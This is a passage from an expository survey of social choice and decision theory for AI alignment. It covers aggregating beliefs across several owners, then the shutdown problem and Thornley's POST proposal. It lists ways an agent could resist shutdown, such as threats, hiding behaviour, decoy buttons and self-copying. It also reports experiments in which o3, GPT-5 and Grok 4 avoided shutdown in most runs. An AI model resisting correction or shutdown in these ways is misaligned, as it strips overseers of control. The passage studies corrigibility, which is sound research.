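Mishra is right, though, that a developer can't present a trained model as simply reflecting what people want. In the example with five voters, the same honest answers lead Borda counting to select red and majority voting to select blue. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) adds another option by showing that one fixed setting of a model's parameters can match the expected impact of picking a person at random and following their preferences. A developer who wants to protect minorities has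 a reason to use something like that, while one who wants to maximize average welfare has a reason to use Nash learning or to ask annotators how much they care.

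## Unanimity against expected utility

Annotators who report how much they care about an outcome supply the strength of their preferences, which Arrow's conditions leave out. In 1955 John Harsanyi showed that if a group's members agree about the probabilities, the group can use this information to respect their unanimous preferences and still maximize expected utility. If the members disagree about the probabilities, the group usually can't do both.

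### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose that Alice, Bob and the group they form all rank gambles by expected utility, using the same probabilities. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever Alice and Bob both are. Harsanyi's theorem is that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's, plus a constant. The idea of the proof is short:

1. If two gambles have the same expected utility for Alice and the same expected utility for Bob, the group is indifferent between them. The group's valuation of a gamble therefore depends only on those two numbers.
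2. Tossing a coin to choose between two gambles averages Alice's two expected utilities, and likewise Bob's. It also averages the group's, because the group maximizes expected utility too.
3. So whenever we average the inputs, the group's valuation averages as well, and the same is true of biased coins. Only a weighted sum plus a constant behaves this way.

A stronger unanimity condition makes the weights positive but doesn't determine their size, so Alice and Bob still have to decide how much weight each of them gets.

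### A bet on the weather

Alice and Bob share a house and have to paint the front door. Alice wants green and Bob wants blue, and each gives their own color a utility of 1 and the other color 0. They don't care about the weather, but Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of rain on Saturday and Bob thinks there is a 10% chance. If they toss a coin for the color, each has an expected utility of 0.5. If they agree that Alice will choose if it rains and Bob will choose if it doesn't, each has an expected utility of 0.9, so they both prefer this deal to the coin toss.

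Now let the group be a single maximizer of expected utility that puts weight w on Alice's utility and 1 − w on Bob's, and gives rain a probability of q. Green is worth w to the group and blue is worth 1 − w. The deal is worth

qw + (1 − q)(1 − w).

If the group averages the two forecasts, q is one half and the deal is worth one half, whatever w is. A coin toss is also worth one half. The group is therefore indifferent between the two options, even though both members strictly prefer the same one.

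With different numbers, the same problem arises for a different choice. If w = 0.6 and q = 0.6, the deal is worth 0.52 and beats the coin toss. But the group prefers a lottery that lets Alice choose with probability 0.85, which is worth 0.57, even though Alice and Bob both expect more from the deal. A group whose forecast lies between Alice's and Bob's can avoid such cases only by giving one of them more weight and adopting that person's forecast. Since green and blue are the only outcomes, the group then ranks every plan as that person does, which makes that person a dictator.

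Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved a general version of this conflict in 1979, and Philippe Mongin proved another in 1995. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which the group actively prefers the wrong option. A robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Splitting it gives each of them 20. Giving the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green gives each an expected 27.

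A robot that weights them equally will split the cake whatever its color, because the split is worth 20 to it and giving either person the whole cake is worth only 15. It does the same for any weight on Alice between one third and two thirds. Outside that range, it gives the whole cake to the same person every time, so no fixed weights produce the bet that both people want.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

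Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) deny in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that a group should always respect unanimity. In their example, two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, so each wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is better than five in six, and they can't both be right. Mongin had called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, because it exists only where a disagreement about facts cancels out a disagreement about what is desirable.

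Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply the unanimity condition only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome. They prove that, if beliefs can divide events as finely as we like, a group meets this condition exactly when its utilities are a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs. The condition doesn't apply to the deal over the front door, so the group may be indifferent to it.

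Surprisingly, a condition about agreed probabilities determines what the group believes when people disagree. The proof starts from an event to which everyone gives a probability of one half. Everyone is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The group has to be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of one half. A geometric argument extends this to all events.

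Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, defend a related restriction on the ground that beliefs can be mistaken but tastes can't. They respect a unanimous preference only if a single set of beliefs could justify it for everybody. No single set of beliefs justifies the deal over the door for both Alice and Bob, since Alice should want it only if rain is more likely than not, and Bob only if rain is less likely than not.

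But people can also agree about a probability for bad reasons. Suppose Alice knows that the thief was either the cook or the butler, and Bob knows that it was either the cook or the gardener. Each may give the cook a probability of one half, although together they have enough information to be certain it was the cook. Both would rather have 60 cents than a ticket worth a dollar if the cook is guilty, so the restricted condition requires the group to prefer the 60 cents too. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses this problem as "complementary ignorance", a term from Mongin and Marcus Pivato.

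Averaging beliefs also makes a group change its plans. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, gives a version of the duel in which Jones may have a better weapon, and would then win. The gentlemen start with these beliefs:

| | Smith is stronger | Jones is stronger | Jones is better armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's probabilities | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Jones's probabilities | 15% | 15% | 70% |
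| Average | 50% | 10% | 40% |

Suppose everyone learns that Jones is not better armed. If the group updates its averaged beliefs by Bayes' theorem, the odds of 50 to 10 give Smith an 83% chance of being stronger. If the gentlemen update first and the group then averages their new beliefs, the chance is 72%, because Smith now puts it at 94% and Jones at 50%. With the utilities Dietrich chooses, the group favors a duel only if the chance is above 80%. A group that averages its members' updated beliefs therefore plans beforehand to approve the duel if Jones is not better armed, but refuses once it learns that he isn't.

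An outsider can profit from this with a Dutch book. The outsider charges the group 83 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if Smith is stronger, with a full refund if Jones has a special weapon. If the group learns that there is no weapon, the outsider buys the ticket back for 72 cents, and the group has lost 11 cents. To profit either way, the outsider adds a side bet that pays the group 5 cents if there is no weapon and costs it 7.5 cents if there is one. The group considers that bet fair because it puts the odds at 60 to 40 against a weapon. In total, the group loses 6 cents if there is no weapon and 7.5 cents if there is one.

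Dietrich's solution combines utilities by a weighted sum but probabilities by a geometric mean, multiplying people's probabilities together, taking a root and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Smith thinks he is 17 times as likely as Jones to be the stronger man, while Jones thinks they are equally likely. The geometric mean of these ratios is about 4.1, both before and after the news, because Bayes' theorem never changes the ratio between two possibilities that the evidence leaves open. Dietrich proves that when there are at least three possible states of the world, only rules of this kind let the group update properly while its preferences vary continuously with its members' preferences and it respects unanimity whenever all members have the same beliefs.

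The geometric mean has its own drawbacks. If one person assigns three possibilities probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and another assigns them 50%, 10% and 40%, the group assigns 56% to the first possibility, even though both people assign it 50%. Anyone whose beliefs have any weight can also veto a possibility by assigning it probability zero. *Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) shows that averaging remains consistent if new information concerns only propositions on which everyone already agrees, but this doesn't help Smith and Jones because they disagree about the weapon.

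The conflict can also persist when people share the same beliefs, if those beliefs are imprecise. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) represents a person's beliefs by a set of candidate probabilities. Even if everyone has the same set, a counterpart of the Pareto principle conflicts with respecting their tastes.

### Weights that follow the evidence

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) keeps unanimity in full and gives up fixed weights. Its theorem concerns a machine that acts for several people and follows a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy is better for one person without being worse for another, as each person judges it. Such a machine must use Alice's beliefs to estimate how well an action serves Alice, and Bob's beliefs to estimate how well it serves Bob. It must also multiply each person's starting weight by the probability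 that person assigned to what the machine has observed.

If it rains, Alice's and Bob's equal starting weights become 0.9 and 0.1, so the machine paints the door green. If the cake is red, Alice's weight of 0.9 is above the threshold of two thirds, so she gets all of it. If two people have the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, which gives Harsanyi's formula as a special case.

The proof turns the problem into one about a single agent:

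1. The machine can choose between policies at random. Its policies therefore yield a convex set of pairs of expected utilities, and every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of Alice's expected utility by her beliefs and Bob's by his.
2. That sum is also the expected utility of an imaginary agent who thinks that a biased coin has decided everything. On heads, the world works as Alice believes and her utility is the right one to maximize. On tails, the same is true of Bob.
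3. As this agent makes observations, Bayes' theorem raises its probability for heads if Alice predicted them better than Bob. That probability is Alice's current weight.

Critch calls the coin a fiction. Being right about the weather isn't evidence that your favorite color matters more. We can also describe the machine as assigning a 50% chance to rain, and a utility of 0.9 to a green door if it rains but 0.1 if it doesn't. Under this description, it still maximizes expected utility. It avoids Mongin's theorem because the theorem assumes that an outcome's value doesn't depend on facts nobody cares about in themselves, such as the weather.

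Because the weights follow Bayes' theorem, the machine sticks to its original plan, so the Dutch book against Smith and Jones's group doesn't work on it. But its owners may change their minds. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested this in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* with a simulated robot on a grid. One owner wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed one move in five would slip.

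In a world where moves always worked, the robot set off towards goal 2. Each successful move raised the odds in favor of the owner who trusted its moves by a quarter. After eight moves, those odds had grown about sixfold, and the robot turned towards goal 1. The expected reward of the owner who wanted goal 2 then fell sharply. In a slippery world, the first move failed. The trusting owner had thought this impossible, so that owner's weight dropped to zero permanently. Someone in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation, as Desai and colleagues point out, so the agreement has to bind people who now expect nothing from it.

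Critch lists further gaps in the theorem. Giving all the weight to one person is also Pareto-optimal, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a bargain that everybody would accept. The theorem also assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from them. If Bob has seen a weather forecast and Alice hasn't, she should ask him what it said before betting. And people may misreport their beliefs to gain more influence.

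The case for respecting a bet between people with incompatible beliefs depends partly on whether they can leave the arrangement. A government that decides for its citizens can reasonably ignore an agreement that rests on somebody's mistake. Critch, however, considers two countries choosing between one shared AI system and a race to build rival ones. Each country will join only if the shared system looks better by its own beliefs, and telling them that their agreement is spurious gives them no reason to stay.

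### Giving up independence

A fixed weighted sum also never ranks a fair coin toss above both of its possible outcomes. With equal weights, the group is indifferent between a green door, a blue door and a toss, and with a weight of 0.51 on Alice it always paints the door green. Scott Garrabrant's geometric rationality instead ranks options by the product of people's expected utilities. Choosing either color outright scores 0, because one person gets nothing, while a coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If each person's expected utility is calculated from their own beliefs, the deal over the rain scores 0.81, so this rule respects their unanimous preference.

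An expected utility maximizer never prefers a gamble to every one of its possible outcomes, so the rule must break one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Garrabrant rejects independence, and illustrates this with a couple deciding where to live. Suppose their utilities are:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

If they can choose only between Atlanta and Boston, Boston has the higher product of utilities, 0.15 compared with 0.05. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that Bob gets a job in California, in which case they will move there. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice's expected utility is 0.34 and Bob's is 0.82, for a product of about 0.279. With Boston as the fallback, their expected utilities are 0.30 and 0.90, for a product of 0.27. Atlanta is now the better fallback, because Bob does well if he gets the job.

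The obvious objection is that the couple can be exploited. Once the job has fallen through, only Atlanta and Boston remain, and they should be willing to pay to switch to Boston. Garrabrant replies that they will refuse. Like an agent that follows updateless decision theory, they keep to the policy that looked best in advance, and they still take into account how well Bob does in the world where he got the job.

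Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, shows why they need this reply. Gustafsson argues against a family of moral views that give priority to people with low expected well-being. The geometric rule with equal weights belongs to this family. Suppose a coin toss picks Alice or Bob, and the couple then chooses between a safe option, which gives each of them 1, and an unequal option, which gives the person picked 1.6 and the other 0.5. If they decide after the toss, they choose the safe option, because the product of their payoffs is 1 rather than 0.8. But before the toss, a plan to choose the unequal option gives each of them an expected 1.05. So if they decide afresh at each step, they follow a plan that both of them expected to be worse.

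Judging every choice from before the toss solves this case, but Gustafsson objects that any such starting point is arbitrary. The start of a decision tree depends on how much of the past someone chose to draw. Starting from an agent's own first choice doesn't solve the problem, because the toss might determine whether Alice or Bob makes the decision. Whoever it was would then be making their first choice after the toss, and would play safe. Starting from the beginning of time also fails, since it is unclear what well-being a person could expect before it was settled that they would exist. The objection is weaker for a contract or a jointly owned machine, where the date of the agreement is a natural place to start, than for parties that are parts of one mind.

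Garrabrant does apply the rule to single minds. *local memes against geometric rationality* cites Kelly betting, in which gamblers size their bets to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth. Garrabrant sees this as respect for "epistemic subagents", the parts of a gambler that hold different beliefs, and adds that Kelly bettors almost certainly end up with all the money in the long run. Natural selection might therefore favor geometric rationality, though Garrabrant calls the case "far from sound". Kelly bettors also maximize expected utility, with the logarithm of wealth as their utility, so their success is no evidence against independence.

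An economy may be a better example of a lasting optimizer that breaks the axiom, according to *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*. Someone who cares about a possible event may spend money preparing for it, and then has less influence over what the economy produces if the event doesn't happen.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) uses the idea of a product but keeps the independence axiom. It concerns an updateless AI system that has to learn what people value. The system gives even odds to two hypotheses, that people value rainbows and that they value puppies, and will soon observe which is true. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies.

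If each hypothesis concerns only the world in which it is true, the best policy is to observe people and make what they value, which has an expected value of 95. But a hypothesis can also assign value to what the system would have done in the other world. Demski calls these hypotheses "nosy neighbors". If both hypotheses count the two worlds equally, making rainbows in both is worth 200 if people value rainbows and nothing otherwise, for an expected value of 100. Matching people's values is still worth only 95, so an updateless system makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies.

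Demski's remedy is to treat the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. By default, if they reach no agreement, the system acts as an ordinary updating agent would. The system looks for the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over this default, a rule known as the Nash bargaining solution. In this example, neither hypothesis can gain without the other losing, so the system can keep to the default and make what people turn out to value.

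The chosen policy is Pareto-optimal for the hypotheses, so it maximizes expected utility under some prior, and in that sense the system obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. But that prior differs from the system's actual one. In this example, it would have to give rainbows a probability of about 47% instead of 50%, and at 47% all the reasonable policies tie. Demski gives up the link between the system's actual uncertainty and the weights it acts on.

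A commenter objects that if it really makes no difference under either hypothesis which world is the actual one, the system should make rainbows, because they take fewer resources to make. Demski agrees if the even odds are the best description of what people want. If the odds express uncertainty about people's true values, Demski prefers a policy that is guaranteed to do reasonably well by those values, whatever they are. Choosing this policy lowers expected utility by 5 points on the system's own estimate, so anyone who thinks an agent should always maximize that estimate will reject it.

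The proposal also fails when one hypothesis is the exact opposite of another. Any gain for one is then a loss for its opposite, so every policy that leaves both at least as well off as the default gives them gains of zero. This makes the product of all the gains zero, so maximizing it gives no reason to adopt a change that would benefit all the other hypotheses. If every hypothesis has an opposite, which Demski expects to be common with machine learning, no change can benefit some hypotheses without hurting others. Demski suggests bargaining only within a coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes people's true values, but does not yet have a rule for choosing the coalition.

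## Accepting shutdown while having complete preferences

Even if a machine bargains carefully between hypotheses about what people value, all of its hypotheses may be wrong, and its owners will then want to switch it off. But with almost any goal, an agent that maximizes expected utility can usually achieve more by continuing to run, so it has a reason to stop them.

### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with people's attempts to correct it. They study a simple case, the shutdown problem, in which an agent has a shutdown button and should meet five requirements:

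1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. Any agents it builds, including its own successors, also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues the goal its programmers gave it.

The third requirement matters because an agent that wanted to shut down might do something dangerous to frighten people into pressing the button.

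An obvious design gives the agent its normal utility function until someone presses the shutdown button, and then a second one that rewards shutting down. Suppose the agent expects its normal work to be worth 10. If shutting down is worth 4, the agent will use resources to keep people from pressing the button. If shutting down is worth 12, it will use resources to make them press it. Only a value of exactly 10 removes both incentives, and that value has to change whenever the agent expects more or less from its normal work.

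Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference method keeps the two values equal by adding a correction, so that after a press the agent gets the utility it would have expected without one. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent won't give up anything to change the probability of a press, but they also find two faults in the method.

First, the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button, which gives it a reason to have the button pressed whenever its luck is bad. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. If the agent instead builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, which is worth 10. The correction makes the case with a press worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm.

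The second fault concerns the fourth requirement. An agent that writes control software for construction machines won't accept any inconvenience to make them stop when someone presses the button, because the correction compensates the agent if they fail to stop.

Soares and colleagues showed that some natural ways of combining two utility functions fail to meet all five of their requirements, and suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximization. They did not prove that the requirements are inconsistent.

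### Three theorems

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) leaves out the fourth requirement. An agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause a press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley's three theorems show how ordinary conditions on preferences make this combination hard to achieve, without assuming that the agent maximizes expected utility.

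In the first theorem, the agent can try to prevent a press, leave the button alone, or try to cause a press. The theorem assumes that:

- the agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available;
- its preferences are transitive;
- it judges an action by predicting what will follow, including its own next choice;
- it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a correspondingly lower chance of Y;
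- it doesn't mind shifting probability between prospects that it values equally;
- it doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself, only about the results.

Suppose that continuing to run is worth 10. The table shows what each action is worth for three possible values of shutting down.

| Action | Chance of a press | Shutdown worth 4 | Shutdown worth 10 | Shutdown worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
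| Prevent | 10% | 9.4 | 10 | 10.2 |
| Leave | 50% | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Cause | 90% | 4.6 | 10 | 11.8 |

The proof depends only on which outcome the agent prefers, not on the numbers. Because the agent doesn't care about the tampering itself, the three actions differ to it only in the chance of a press. An agent that prefers to keep running therefore picks the action that makes a press least likely, and one that prefers to shut down picks the action that makes it most likely.

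An agent with no preference either way has no such reason to tamper. The second theorem shows that an agent with complete preferences can rarely be in that position. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, it values them equally, so by transitivity it prefers any improved version of X to Y, however small the improvement.

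Thornley's example is an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can discover from zero to five facts in either a short life or a long one, and for a given length of life it prefers more facts to fewer. This gives 36 pairs of a short life and a long one. The agent doesn't value any two long lives equally, so each short life can be equal in value to at most one of them. The agent can therefore lack a preference in at most six pairs, and it has a reason to influence the button in at least thirty.

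Tampering usually takes time and resources, which might seem enough to deter the agent. The third theorem shows that the deterrent weakens as agents become more patient. It assumes complete and transitive preferences that don't depend on what else is available. It also assumes that the agent cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when a press comes. Consider four plans for the fact-finding agent:

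| Plan | Facts today | Facts tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 125 |
| B | 50 | 100 |
| C | 60 | 75 |
| D | 50 | none, because it has shut down |

Suppose the agent is patient enough to give up 10 facts today for 25 more tomorrow. It then prefers A to B and B to C. Because its preferences are complete, it can also compare B with D. If it likes B at least as much as D, it prefers A to D, so it will sacrifice 10 of today's facts to avoid shutting down. If it prefers D to B, it also prefers D to C, so it will sacrifice 10 of today's facts to shut down. A more patient agent might give up 20 facts today for 25 tomorrow, and by the same argument it would sacrifice 20 to influence the button.

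Being good at a job takes patience and a fine sense of better and worse, so the theorems link competence to a willingness to tamper with the button. They don't prove a strict contradiction, because "competently" has no exact definition here, and an agent that is indifferent to everything meets all the formal conditions without touching the button. But they do narrow the search for a solution, because apart from that case, an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the conditions.

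### An agent that listens

The sixth condition of the first theorem looks like the easiest to give up, but Thornley doubts that designers could rely on training an agent to dislike tampering with its button. An agent can prevent a press by blocking the way, hiding its behavior, issuing threats, making misleading arguments, building a decoy button or copying itself elsewhere. If designers train against each of these, the agent may learn a list of forbidden tricks rather than a general aversion. Even a general aversion may be too weak to stop the agent when an unusually good opportunity arises.

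Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks this makes the problem look harder than it is. The first theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. Such an agent may prefer to keep running, and also prefer to stop once asked. Thorstad compares it to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also prefer a history in which it obeys the request to one in which it ignores it.

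This is a fair limit on what the theorem shows about agents that care what people want. However, Soares and colleagues had already considered agents that are unsure of their goal and learn it from people, and they gave an example of how such agents could fail. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximize people's inner satisfaction, expecting to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction if it misbehaves. The agent might study which drugs make people feel most satisfied and resist anyone who tried to stop it from giving people those drugs. It would treat people's complaints as information about how satisfied they are, but it would not question the definition of its goal.

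Thorstad and Thornley also address different problems. Thorstad asks whether the theorems show that it is hard to build a competent agent that would stop before causing a catastrophe, and argues that they don't without further assumptions about what the agent believes and values. Thornley wants a safeguard in case the agent's values turn out to be bad. Doubting that they will is a reason to sacrifice less for the safeguard, but doesn't show that it is unnecessary.

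### Choosing to violate a condition of rationality

In the conflicts over logical priors and self-trust, every requirement described something a good reasoner should do. But a good reasoner need not be willing to shut down. If an agent's only goal is to make paperclips, and shutting down would mean fewer paperclips, it is rational for the agent to resist. People want it to accept shutdown for their own protection, so they can ask which condition of rationality they would like it to violate without first deciding whether the condition is correct.

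Thornley calls this kind of work constructive decision theory. Descriptive decision theory is about how agents choose, and normative decision theory is about how they should choose. Constructive decision theory is about how we want artificial agents to choose and how to build agents that choose that way.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes giving up completeness. Someone choosing an ice cream may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If they valued pistachio and mint exactly equally, they would prefer mint with chips to pistachio. Their preferences instead have a gap between pistachio and mint, which a small improvement to the mint doesn't remove.

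Thornley would train agents to have preferences between lives of the same length, but never between lives of different lengths, however much one of them is improved. This condition is called "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). A fact-finding agent that meets it lacks a preference in all 36 pairs of short and long lives. The argument of the third theorem also fails, because the agent can't compare plan D with the others.

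"Preference" here describes behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. This raises the worry that an agent that lacks a preference would choose at random whether to resist shutdown.

Thornley's answer is that in the real world no action fixes the length of the agent's life. Resisting and allowing shutdown both leave some chance of an early end and some chance of a late one. The agent is choosing between gambles that cover the same lengths with different probabilities. Suppose it wants paperclips, and resisting costs one paperclip at the start:

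| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer resists shutdown, but a POST agent compares allowing and resisting one column at a time. Whether shutdown comes early or late, allowing it gives one more paperclip than resisting. Resisting only makes a late shutdown more likely, and the agent doesn't prefer a late shutdown to an early one.

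The argument also needs the condition that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference among them. Thornley illustrates this with an ice cream shop that picks your flavor by spinning a wheel. If you have no preference between the flavors, you won't bribe the owner to bias the wheel. Together with POST, extended from lives to gambles, this condition implies that the agent never gives anything up to change when it will shut down. The argument doesn't guarantee that the agent won't resist shutdown when it can do so without giving anything up.

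With some further conditions, POST leads to a complete rule for choosing. The agent adds up how well a plan does for each possible length of life and ignores how likely the plan makes each length. It behaves roughly as you might if you were certain that you couldn't affect when you will die.

Designers could give up other conditions instead. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, would abandon the requirement that the agent not want its shutdown button pressed. Their agent's goal is to shut down, and it does useful work as a means to that goal. They argue that people can prevent the agent from manipulating them into pressing the button. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the button as part of a game in which a machine assists a person. In its proposal, preferences about shutdown are independent of preferences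 about everything else. Using non-Archimedean utilities also means giving up continuity, so that one consideration can outweigh any amount of another. Giving shutdown that kind of priority is risky because an agent that must preserve its shutdown behavior above all else might use enormous resources checking and rechecking it, as Soares and colleagues note.

### Whether an incomplete agent can lose money

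Many alignment researchers have expected capable agents to end up with complete preferences, because incomplete ones seem exploitable. Suppose you prefer mint ice cream with chips to plain mint, but have no preference between pistachio and either one. If you start with mint with chips, you may accept a swap for pistachio, and then a swap of the pistachio for plain mint. If you would then pay a little to get the chips back, you can end up paying for what you had at the start.

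This money pump is weaker than the one against cyclic preferences. An agent with cyclic preferences wants to make every swap, but an agent with incomplete preferences is merely willing to. It can protect itself by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up. After swapping the mint with chips for pistachio, it refuses to swap the pistachio for anything worse than the mint with chips.

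In 2023 Thornley used this possibility to challenge the idea that "coherence theorems" force capable agents to maximize expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can't establish completeness, because it takes completeness as an axiom. *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* recounts the dispute that followed, in which Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of an agent that is incoherent yet not dominated.

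The ice cream buyer seems to be such an agent. If it starts with pistachio and someone offers plain mint, it tosses a coin. If it got the pistachio by giving up mint with chips, it refuses the same offer. No fixed ranking of the flavors describes both choices, yet the agent never ends up with something worse than it could have kept. A critic can correctly point out that its behavior on each occasion fits some complete ranking, such as one with pistachio on top, but the ranking changes from one occasion to the next, which is what matters for the button.

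Some philosophers reply that letting a choice depend on past offers is irrational, because the past is over and the options are the same. Thornley's proposal doesn't depend on whether they are right. Agents can clearly make a plan and stick to it, so designers only have to train agents that do.

### A deal between subagents

An agent with incomplete preferences may not keep them, even if it can avoid a sure loss. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell model such an agent as a committee whose members can each veto a change, and argue that the members have a reason to give up their vetoes.

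Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two offers the committee receives. In one, the first member gains 3 and the second loses 1, and the other does the reverse. Without a deal, the member who would lose vetoes the offer, and both get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each expects to gain 1. Both therefore want the deal, and once they make it, the agent accepts offers that it used to refuse.

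If the members keep making such deals until none is left that would benefit them all, the agent will act on a weighted sum of their utilities, for the same reason as Critch's machine with several owners. A weighted sum ranks all options, so a POST agent would again rank long lives against short ones and would again have an incentive to tamper.

The argument is serious because it doesn't assume that anyone is trying to exploit the agent, but it does assume that the committee is more than a way of describing the agent. An agent that chooses at random between long and short lives need not contain members who would welcome a deal. Thornley also points out that POST agents have complete preferences once they are deployed. The gaps in their preferences are between options that make the length of the agent's life certain, while its actual choices are all between gambles that it can rank.

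But the rule that ranks those gambles can rank them inconsistently over time. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to early and late shutdown, however likely each is. Under plan A, shutdown has a 10% chance of coming early, and the agent makes 10 paperclips if it comes early and none if it comes late. Under plan B, early and late shutdown are equally likely, and the agent makes no paperclips if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late. The agent prefers A, by 10 to 9.

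Now suppose a fair coin first decides whether the agent can carry out a plan. If it can't, it makes no paperclips, and early and late shutdown are equally likely. Judged before the toss, plan A makes an average of 1.7 paperclips when shutdown comes early and none when it comes late. Plan B makes none when shutdown comes early and an average of 4.5 when it comes late. So the agent prefers B before the toss and A afterwards. Like a geometrically rational agent, it violates independence and must either stick to its plans or want to bind its later self.

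This makes resolve essential to the proposal, and nobody has shown that training can make it last. A tiling result for POST agents would help. Someone asked in a forum thread, *Can we prevent such an agent from having a preference to create agents that do resist shutdown?* One reply was that copies of a POST agent would share its neutrality, and that making a capable successor without it would be difficult. The agent also wouldn't give up anything to delay shutdown by building such a successor. By the same reasoning, though, it wouldn't give up anything to make a successor easier to shut down. The same problem arose with utility indifference and the construction machines.

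### The price of neutrality

Thorstad compares a POST agent to someone who argues that they shouldn't pay their taxes because they would be better off keeping the money whether or not they go to jail. This person ignores that paying makes jail less likely. An agent that compares plans separately for each length of life similarly ignores its influence on how long it lives.

Thornley anticipates this with a similar example, in which you can pay $10 to protect your car's windshield. Ignoring the effect of paying is a mistake for you because you would rather lose $10 than have a broken windshield. Judged by its own preferences, the POST agent makes no such mistake, because it doesn't prefer a long life with more paperclips to a short one with fewer.

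That defends the agent's reasoning, but Thorstad mainly questions the agent's usefulness, since its owners may very much want it to run for longer. In Thorstad's example, an agent has two steps to collect coins and can press a button that gives it three more steps. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both available coins. An agent that chooses at random between the two lengths often passes up the extra time, and the loss can be as large as we like if the coins it could have collected in that time are valuable enough. Designers have to weigh this loss against the chance that the agent's goals are bad.

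### Training agents to be neutral

Some language models have resisted shutdown in experiments. Thorstad reviews one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, all from 2025, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behavior in three models by telling them exactly how to comply. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions rather than self-preservation.

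Training for POST uses an unusual reward. The agent plays the same small game many times without remembering earlier rounds. Its reward for a coin of value *c* in round *i* is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where *a* is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose the same length of life, *k* is the number of lengths available, *m* is the most it could collect in a life of that length, and λ is a constant below 1. Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent chose the long life in the first two rounds. In the third round, another long life multiplies its reward by 0.9, while a short one multiplies it by about 1.11. An agent that could remember would alternate. One that can't remember does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting as much as it can.

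Thornley and colleagues first tried this on very simple agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the behavior carries over to new situations in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They trained neural networks on 976 small grids containing coins and a button that delays shutdown, and tested them on 200 others. They scored neutrality from 0, for always choosing the same length of time before shutdown, to 1, for choosing two lengths equally often. They measured usefulness as the share of available coins that an agent collected, given the length it had chosen.

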